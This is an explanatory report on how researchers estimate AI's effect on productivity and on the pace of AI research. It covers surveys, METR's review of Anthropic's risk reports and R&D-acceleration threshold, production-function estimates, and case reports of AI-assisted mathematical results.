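METR has since applied the approach to about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from before and after the release of a new Claude model. According to Anthropic, early results suggest that newer models save considerably more time than older ones. METR also found that Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. The correlation suggests that tasks with higher estimates do tend to take longer, but it doesn't show that the estimates are the right size. If Claude's estimates were exactly twice the true times, the correlation would be perfect and every time savings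 factor would be twice as high as it should be. Comparisons between models would still be valid if Claude overestimated by the same proportion for the tasks people gave to each model, because the error would cancel out.

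## What researchers report about AI's share of their work

METR's transcripts covered seven people, and only the hours they spent with a coding agent. Surveys are cheap and can cover hundreds of people and all of their work. But the answers rely on people's guesses about how they would have worked without AI, and the answers change depending on whether the question is about time, output or value.

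### Time, output and value

Suppose Mara spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing programs, and each document or program takes her an hour. An AI then halves the time a program takes but doesn't help with documents. She still splits her day equally, so she finishes four documents and eight programs instead of four of each.

Her old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, so on that work she is 1.33 times as fast. Her new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so on that work she is 1.5 times as fast. Her output, counted in finished items, is also 1.5 times what it was. The value of her work depends on how much each extra program is worth to her. If value is the square root of the product of documents and programs, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 1.41 times.

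METR (2026) uses these numbers for a software engineer and adds a case where AI makes a bigger difference. Each program takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

| Measure | Programs twice as fast | Programs five times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed-up on the old day's work | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Gain in value | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Speed-up on the new day's work | 1.5 | 3 |

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove that the gain in value lies between the two speed-ups if people divide their time as well as they can and doubling everything they make doubles its value. In the second case, Mara could use AI to make 1.67 times as much of everything she made before, so if she chooses a different mix, it must be worth at least 1.67 times as much as her old one. Without AI, she could have made a third of everything she makes now. She chose her old mix instead, so it must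 have been worth at least a third of her new one, and the gain can't be more than threefold. The gain can fall outside the range between the two speed-ups if she misjudges how much AI helps with each task.

The gap between time saved and value gained is widest for work that people do only because AI has made it easy. METR calls these Cadillac tasks. Cunningham and Whitfill give the example of one of them, who began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. The work took minutes instead of months, but they consider the gain in value modest. He had built almost no apps before, which suggests that they were never worth much to him compared with the effort.

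A single job like this can largely determine someone's survey answer. Suppose a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to make a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand, and AI doesn't help with the other 36 hours. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the speed-up is 3.9 times, even if nobody needed the website.

Extra work can also be useful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. Anthropic says the work wouldn't have happened otherwise, so the fixes were probably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

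### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. They had been programming for 12 years on average but had used AI agents for only seven months.

METR asked people one question about speed and three about value. The value questions were how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

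The median answer was 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the question. METR had expected the value figure to be lower than the speed figure because of Cadillac tasks, and was surprised that the gap wasn't larger.

METR also asked about value at other dates, and the median answers were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5x for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the gain that programmers in METR's first trial expected at about that time, although AI was actually slowing them down.

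METR found participants through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's professional networks. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded. Respondents may have thought unusually hard about AI or held unusual views about it, so the medians may not be typical of technical workers.

METR asked about value in several ways so that it could check whether each person's answers were consistent. Someone who says they would have produced half as much value without AI should also say that last month's work would have taken two months without it. The two questions gave noticeably different results, although the answers were moderately correlated. METR also gave each response points for anomalies, such as shares of working time that added up to far more than 100 per cent, or more experience with AI agents than with language models. It removed the 10 of 359 responses that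 scored more than five points. These checks catch careless answers but miss someone who overestimates AI's help by the same amount in every question.

METR looked more closely at seven people who had reported gains of at least 10x on two or more value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was somewhat suspicious of another two because their descriptions didn't match what it thought agents could do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this showed greater speed or quantity, not value. METR knew too little about the remaining two to judge.

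METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Their estimates may be more accurate because they know about METR's earlier finding that programmers overestimated how much AI helped them. They may also be overreacting to that finding, doing different work, or less able to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation but can't tell from the survey which is right.

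### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. Anthropic reports that, on average, they used Claude in 60 per cent of their work and estimated that it made them 50 per cent more productive. The options in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* were bands such as "I get 20-40% more done in the same time", so the average productivity gain depends partly on the number chosen to represent each band. According to Business Insider's *Anthropic studied its own engineers to see how AI is changing work*, 27 per cent of the work done with Claude would not otherwise have happened, including "nice-to-have dashboards". If the 60 and 27 per cent figures both refer to working time, this extra work made up about 16 per cent of all the respondents' work.

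In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Its main evidence that the model couldn't do so was a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it.

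METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that this survey provides little evidence about the level of risk. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1 per cent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45 per cent. METR also doubts that employees can judge the limits of a model they have barely used. It classes both problems as significant issues.

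METR considers the small sample and the framing to be minor issues. The survey's title named the safety level Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the table with the crucial question had a label saying it covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic contacted the five employees who initially gave answers other than "unlikely", and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but following up on only one kind of answer can still bias the result. If a fifth of the 16 employees had misunderstood the question, Anthropic would, on average, find one mistake among the five and miss about two among the other eleven.

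Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR called this miscount a significant issue in its original review and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests and on Opus 4.6 having been public for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option such as "<1% chance" or the freedom to enter any percentage.

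In April 2026, Anthropic published a similar survey of 18 employees about its next model, Claude Mythos Preview. One employee thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50 per cent chance of doing so after three months of work on its software. Anthropic suspected that discussing the question with the employees would lower these numbers, as it had before, but this time it left the answers unchanged.

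Anthropic's best-known figure comes from a separate poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, in which the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic first published the result as a geometric mean of about 4x, with very little detail about what it had asked.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from an AI safety organisation, objects that a fourfold gain could mean several different things:

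- Anthropic would do equally well without AI if all its staff worked four times as fast.
- It would do equally well without AI if it had four times as many similar staff.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.
- AI did three quarters of the work.

Having everyone work four times as fast is worth much more than having four times as many people, because some jobs are hard to divide. Saying that AI has this effect is also a much stronger claim than saying it sped up last week's work fourfold, because that work may include Cadillac tasks. The post's author guesses, with low confidence, that AI was worth about as much to Anthropic as having everyone work 1.55 times as fast.

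Anthropic has since explained that the 4x applies to "the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". This wording excludes a website someone made only because it was easy. By Cunningham and Whitfill's argument, the gain in value would be at least fourfold if the answers were accurate and covered exactly the same work as before. But people can do different work within the same kind of project. A researcher who used to make four charts of an experiment might now make forty, and the extra thirty-six may not be worth much.

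Anthropic believes the true gain in March was "somewhat lower" than 4x, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases. It still finds the overall claim plausible and says a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI. It doesn't expect research progress to speed up by the same factor, because experiments also need computing power. In August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company described its research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast.

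Anthropic followed up on several claims, made in the first weeks of internal use, that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges a selection bias, because it investigated only claims of success and could have missed contributions that people had underrated.

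### Correcting the answers

Anthropic suggests discounting its staff's estimates but doesn't say by how much. Redwood Research's figure of 1.55 is a judgement rather than a correction calculated from the survey. METR thinks it is hard to tell how much surveys overstate the gains. It knows of only one study, its own trial with 16 programmers, that measured both people's beliefs about AI and its real effect on them.

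Even if Anthropic's staff made the same error, there would be more than one way to correct for it. The programmers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, and dividing Anthropic's 4x by that factor gives 2.7x. Another way is to correct the time saved, which the programmers overestimated by 39 percentage points. A 4x speed-up saves 75 per cent of the time, so the corrected saving would be 36 per cent, a speed-up of about 1.6x. We can't tell from one trial which method is right. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used lines of code instead of self-reports and estimates a gain of more than 2x from coding agents alone.

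The size of the error may also have changed. The trial's programmers mostly used an AI-assisted code editor, whereas Anthropic's researchers were judging their own company's product. People's estimates of the time an unattended agent saves may be off by more or less than the programmers' estimates were.

The programmers also didn't seem to choose different tasks because they had AI, so they mainly misjudged time. Many people answering surveys in 2026 had changed their work, and may have counted the hours saved on Cadillac tasks as a gain in value. The correction from the trial wouldn't remove that error. Some people have heard of the trial and already lower their estimates, as METR's staff may have done, so correcting their answers again would make the gain look too small.

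METR couldn't use its newer trial, from late 2025, to update the correction reliably because so many programmers avoided working without AI. For future surveys, it recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about the gains across a company. It also recommends asking respondents how much money they would want in return for giving up AI for a month, then actually taking it away from some of them.

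A trend may be more reliable than any single estimate. As with the transcripts, if respondents overestimated by the same factor both times, the error would cancel out, and the rise from 1.3x in March 2025 to 2x in March 2026 would mean that AI's benefit grew about 1.5-fold. However, METR's respondents gave both estimates in the same survey, so they had to recall 2025. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would also let it compare their forecast of 2.5x for March 2027 with what they report then.

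## How much of a laboratory's progress is due to AI

Surveys record how much researchers think AI helps them. Some AI companies' safety policies depend instead on how much AI speeds up the whole company's progress. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly because, in its view, the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it replaced the researchers.

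### Company thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models. The version in force since July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches it when two conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to AI research.
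- The increase is plausibly attributable to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The first condition allows the company to cross the threshold based on a forecast. The second leaves unclear whether AI must account for all of the doubling or only most of it. In April, Anthropic had used the stricter-sounding phrase "sustained, AI-attributable doubling of the overall pace" of its progress.

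Other companies have set different thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a level for models that improve on how researchers worked in 2024 by as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineering assistant would. Its highest level was for fully automated AI research. One sign of that would be producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that speed for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 had a level for AI that had substantially accelerated AI development compared with historical rates, and another for AI that could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. A randomised trial could test whether a model meets OpenAI's lower level, because that level concerns help to individual researchers, whereas Anthropic's threshold requires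 an estimate for the whole company.

### Just under two, then two

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was a speedup of just under 2 times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true speedup was more than 2 times.

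METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. No method described below could distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a policy that changes at exactly 2 depends heavily on how the company handles uncertainty.

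In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this conclusion on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The statement therefore establishes that the threshold applies, but does not measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research at the time.

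### From lines of code to research output

Researchers can estimate AI's effect without a survey by starting from something a company can count, such as code. Anthropic reported that its contributors each added eight times as much code per day to its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa used this figure to estimate how much more research each person was producing.

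Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because researchers also read, think, write and plan experiments. Kwa combines the two kinds of work with a formula:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Economists call this formula a Cobb–Douglas production function. A production function is a rule for how much output a set of inputs yields. If β is one half, code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output per researcher is multiplied by 8^0.5, or about 2.83. By the same rule, with equal weights, Mara's day was 1.41 times as valuable when she wrote twice as many programs and the same number of documents.

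The result depends heavily on β, which Kwa set at roughly the median of the values people thought reasonable when asked. The formula gives 1.9 times as much output if researchers used to spend 30 per cent of their time coding, and 4.3 times as much if they used to spend 70 per cent.

The result depends surprisingly little on how easily code can replace other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the Cobb–Douglas formula. Kwa tried a range of elasticities, keeping β at one half.

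| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Output per researcher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (code is a poor substitute) | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 (code is a good substitute) | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

If code is a poor substitute, researchers who can code faster soon have all the code they need and spend more time on other work, so AI must speed up coding more for them to write eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all day coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects cancel when code output rises about sevenfold or eightfold, so the agreement in the last column is partly luck.

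The extreme case is impossible. If every line of code required a fixed amount of other work, researchers who no longer had to spend half their time coding could only double their output of both.

### Wordy code and useless code

These figures assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was in 2024, but AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first randomised trial, the ten programmers who finished tasks both with and without AI wrote an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. With the middle estimate of 1.83, Anthropic's eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold, and the figure for output per researcher falls from 2.8 times to about 2.1 times.

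Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Code per contributor was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in the next quarter. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones they replaced.

A researcher can also ask for code that hardly matters. METR's staff have used AI to draw diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. These are "Cadillac tasks", which people do because AI has made them easy. Researchers may also write more code because it has become more fun. In the simple formula, output per researcher is less than twice the old level only if more than half of today's lines are padding or useless.

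AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a one-off chart, more than code that controls a large experiment. Allowing for this lowers Kwa's original estimate of 2.8 to between 2.3 and 2.7, and also correcting for wordiness lowers it to between 1.8 and 2.1. On the other hand, Kwa assumed that AI gives no help with reading, planning or writing. If it makes that work just 1.3 times as fast, the original estimate rises to 3.2.

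Kwa settles on about 2.5, and notes that others at METR disagree. Anthropic could use its own records to narrow the range, by checking how its researchers divide their time and having experienced engineers judge a random sample of the code. The share of code that AI writes is much less informative. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's production systems by August, but that would be true whether Claude took half the time an engineer would have taken or a tenth of it.

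### From one researcher to the whole company

A researcher who can set up ten experiments in a day still needs computers to run them. Kwa therefore uses a second formula, from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for the company's overall pace:

pace of progress = (labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

Labour means the effective work of researchers, including AI's help, and compute means computing power. With the same compute, researchers who are 2.83 times as productive make progress 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55). They would have to be 3.52 times as productive to double the pace. Under the first formula, that would require about 12 times as much code as before, rather than 8 times.

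This could reconcile Kwa's estimate with Anthropic's statement in April that it was "well short of" a doubling. Anthropic did not publish its method, so Kwa could only guess that the two estimates were of different quantities. The exponents are also judgements about how much laboratories depend on people and computers. Nobody has measured them, for example by giving some of a company's teams twice as much compute as others.

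### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure Anthropic's pace more directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it kept a team at the company equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free AI use for the analysis. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline requests for data. METR had no access to the unreleased models and did not ask to try them.

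The main evidence METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score for each model. It uses item response theory, the method Riedl and Weidmann used to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time, so models don't all have to be run on the same tests. According to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal.

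To detect an acceleration, one plots each model's score against its date and fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen date. The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one is the change in pace. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, so Anthropic made roughly two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. Scores rose by about 29 points a year in the later period, which implies about 15 a year in the earlier one.

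The estimate was about 1.7 before the latest unreleased models were added to the data, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no lasting change in pace, could explain the data from public models alone. The unreleased models make that explanation less likely, but they don't rule out a jump followed by a smaller acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the old one, also fits well.

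METR's 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. One such assumption is how task difficulty is distributed, which determines how many points separate two strong models. Under other assumptions the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

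| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9x (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative assumptions | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| dprkay's fit, after a jump at Mythos | 1.63x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, with 1.3x or 3x not surprising |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less specialised for tests than its competitors'. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the starting point.

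METR also used a different comparison period from the one in Anthropic's policy, which compares today's pace with the fastest that Anthropic sustained before AI helped much. METR used an average over 19 months that included a relatively slow stretch, so the acceleration looks larger than it would under the policy. But AI was already helping somewhat in 2025, which makes METR's ratio smaller than it would be if the comparison period had been one without AI.

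METR's overall judgement of "about twice" applies to well-specified tasks, the kind a test can grade, and not everyone on its team agreed with that judgement. It also relies on evidence that readers can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, which it described in general terms. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

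Publishing the redacted evidence would let other people check whether METR had interpreted it reasonably. They might still disagree, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. The published scores support an acceleration of some size, but the case for a doubling depends partly on trusting METR.

### Where the 80 per cent comes from

METR guessed that about 80 per cent of the acceleration in October 2026 was due to AI. It called this judgement substantially uncertain, and its reasons are redacted. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, did not explain the change. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

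Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the company's progress was due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to put into practice, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the largest cause.

The 80 per cent is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of the research itself. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of 1.8. If the causes multiply each other's effects, as in the formulas above, the factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives 1.7. Whether this meets Anthropic's threshold depends on how the ambiguous second condition is read. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reads the policy as requiring an overall doubling that is plausibly due to AI, and concludes that Anthropic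 had already met the threshold. On the stricter reading, AI has to supply the whole doubling, and 1.7 is too low.

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. By Greenblatt's formula, if researchers really were 12 times as productive, the company would progress 3.9 times as fast, about twice what METR found.

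The poll estimates may be too high, as METR's first trial suggests. But Cotra argues that doubling a company's progress takes far more than the 3.52-fold gain in Kwa's calculation. A model's capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of improvement a year. To double the total from two units to four without faster growth in training compute, better methods must supply three units a year, which means they must arrive three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

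Finding better methods requires both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and experiment compute stays the same, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. The easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra estimates that the gain needed by now is perhaps 10 times, though this is very uncertain. Her estimate is close to the staff's figure of 12, but the agreement only weakly supports the two figures, because the model has several adjustable assumptions and the polls counted emoji reactions on a messaging service.

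### Computers bought because of AI

METR's statement about training compute leaves out the computers that researchers use for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it also has a strong reason to buy more computers for experiments, and that counting these separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 per cent.

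The argument uses Greenblatt's formula. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company has C times as much experiment compute as before, progress is K^0.55 × C^0.45 times as fast. The benefit of adding a little more compute is proportional to (K/C)^0.55, so it rises with researchers' productivity and falls as compute grows. If the price of compute stays the same, the company should keep adding it until C equals K, when an extra computer is worth what it was before AI. Progress is then K times as fast. Because the two effects multiply, it is natural to divide the credit in proportion to the exponents, with 55 per cent for AI's help with labour and 45 per cent for compute. Dividing the 80 per cent of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI in this way attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI and 36 per cent to experiment compute, with the remaining 20 per cent due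 to other causes.

Suppose nothing else changed and K and C are both 2. The formula gives the pace under each combination.

| | Old amount of experiment compute | Twice as much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers without AI | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| Researchers with AI | 1.46 | 2.00 |

If AI vanished tomorrow and the company kept its computers, its pace would fall from 2.00 to 1.37. If AI had never existed, the company would not have bought the extra computers, and the pace would be 1.00. The first comparison credits AI with part of the doubling and the second with all of it, though both accept every number in the table. (The Shapley value gives AI 55 per cent, almost exactly Tadepalli's split.)

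Anthropic's policy does not make clear which of these comparisons to use. Its second condition contrasts AI's automation of research with faster growth in compute, which suggests counting compute separately. Doing so, with METR's overall doubling, lowers AI's own factor from about 1.7 to about 1.4. But a company that bought computers only because AI had given its researchers more experiments to run could reasonably say that AI caused the growth in compute. This kind of attribution needs a limit, because Anthropic also earns money for computers by selling access to Claude, and under a broad enough rule, most of the budget would be attributed to AI.

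The table is useful to someone who wants to slow AI development, however one divides the credit. Keeping AI but holding experiment compute at its old level would reduce the pace from 2.00 to 1.46. Tadepalli argues that this result favours regulating research compute. The second comparison may be better for forecasting how the next model will change the pace, because the company will probably respond to that model by buying computers too.

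The dispute is also about what Anthropic did. Tadepalli's split assumes that extra compute costs no more per unit than the company's existing compute, which is probably false when chips are scarce or have to be taken from training and customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) summarises the calculations for this case. AI would deserve 80 per cent of the credit it shares with experiment compute only if the cost of an extra unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute, or if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds the second condition very hard to believe.

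One researcher told METR they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". That supports Tadepalli's view that compute had become more valuable, but it also suggests that the company had not yet added as much compute as its researchers could use. If so, AI's share is higher than 44 per cent.

Spending figures can't yet settle how much of a laboratory's progress is due to AI. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That total covers training and serving customers as well as experiments. Growth in experiment compute could explain an acceleration only if it exceeded the earlier trend. Experiment compute was presumably growing before October 2025 too, and the company needed some of that growth just to maintain its old pace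 as ideas became harder to find.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that AI companies publish how they allocate their compute, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. Testing Tadepalli's argument would require figures for experiment compute that start before October 2025. Budget requests from the same period could help show how much of any increase in that compute the company bought because AI had given its researchers more to test.

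## Case reports of results credited to AI

A case report describes how one result came about, whereas estimates for a whole laboratory combine thousands of pieces of work. The term comes from medicine, where doctors publish accounts of individual patients with an unusual illness or recovery. In AI-assisted research, a case report may be a full paper, a paragraph in a company's announcement or a post on social media. To compare such uneven accounts, one can ask the same six questions of each: who chose the problem, what the prompt contained, how many attempts the AI made, who intervened, who checked the result, and what earlier human work it used.

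### The unit distance conjecture

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. In 1946 Erdős found that a grid with smaller spacing can give more. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point in the middle of a large unit grid has 16 others at distance √65, but only 4 at distance 1. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns all 16 into unit distances and gives about 8n pairs. Using numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways than 65 raises the total to n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

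In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had found arrangements that do. For infinitely many values of n, they have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The model's proof gave no value for δ, but the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries, and used known tools from algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist.

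OpenAI chose the problem as part of a collection of Erdős problems but did not say how large the collection was. It described the model as general-purpose and said nobody had trained it specifically for mathematics, equipped it to search through proof strategies, or aimed it at this problem. If so, people had little opportunity to build hints into the set-up. One OpenAI researcher ran the model and two others checked the proof, although the paper's only named author is OpenAI.

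OpenAI calls the result autonomous, whereas Northeastern Global News writes that humans guided the search. The article gives no example of such guidance, and OpenAI knows far more about what happened, but it also benefits from calling the result autonomous. According to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), several mathematicians had early access to the result, and one of them, Daniel Litt, also described it as produced autonomously. A mathematician can tell from the proof whether the result is correct, but not how many people helped find it. OpenAI published only an abridged version of the model's chain of thought, the text the model wrote while working.

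After confirming the proof, OpenAI ran its models on the same problem again with different amounts of computation and published their success rates. Such a test helps to show whether the first success was a fluke, but few case reports include one. The rates don't apply to the rest of the collection, because OpenAI chose to retest this problem after a model had solved it.

The earlier human work is easy to identify here. Number theorists had developed the tools long before, and the model applied them to a question about points in a plane. "The model did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming," the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck told Scientific American. Several experts OpenAI consulted thought a proof of the conjecture would have been much richer mathematically than a counterexample, because it would probably have needed new insights that mathematicians could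 use elsewhere. But hardly anyone had expected number theory of this depth to matter in plane geometry. Thomas Bloom, who co-wrote a companion paper about the proof, asked whether the proof had improved our understanding of discrete geometry and answered with a "moderated yes".

### The Jacobian counterexample

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) is undone by the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²). The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches small regions around each point. Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) explains that if the determinant is non-zero at a point, the map can be undone close to that point. The Jacobian conjecture held that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number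 everywhere, a single polynomial map undoes the original everywhere.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in a casual post on X. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, he had used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Monash Lens took the headline of its article, *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, from his post.

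Alpöge's announcement credited Akhil Mathew with "prompting the question" and Fable with work leading to the map, as Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The first phrase most naturally means that Mathew suggested the problem, but it could also mean that he wrote the prompt for the language model. The second is harder to interpret, because Fable may have written down the finished map or may have narrowed the possibilities until Alpöge could see the answer. These contributions would deserve different amounts of credit, and we would need a log of the work to know which one Fable made.

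A reader can check the map without that log by multiplying out the determinant and finding two different points that the map sends to the same place, which shows that it has no inverse. Lean code appeared on the day of the announcement. Ramos and colleagues also verified the map in Isabelle, a different proof checker, so their check does not depend on Lean.

Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be very unlikely to find it. This is indirect evidence about the number of attempts. When a success could have come from trying millions of random candidates, the unreported number of attempts might explain it entirely. Here, Alpöge or Fable must have had a good idea of where to look, but the counterexample doesn't show which of them did.

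### An algorithm for 3-SAT

Solving a 3-SAT problem means deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every choice takes up to 2^n steps. By August 2026 the record was about 1.307^n steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems. For 100 variables, that cuts the number of steps from about 10^30 to about 4 × 10^11. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the base of the exponential could not be brought arbitrarily close to 1.

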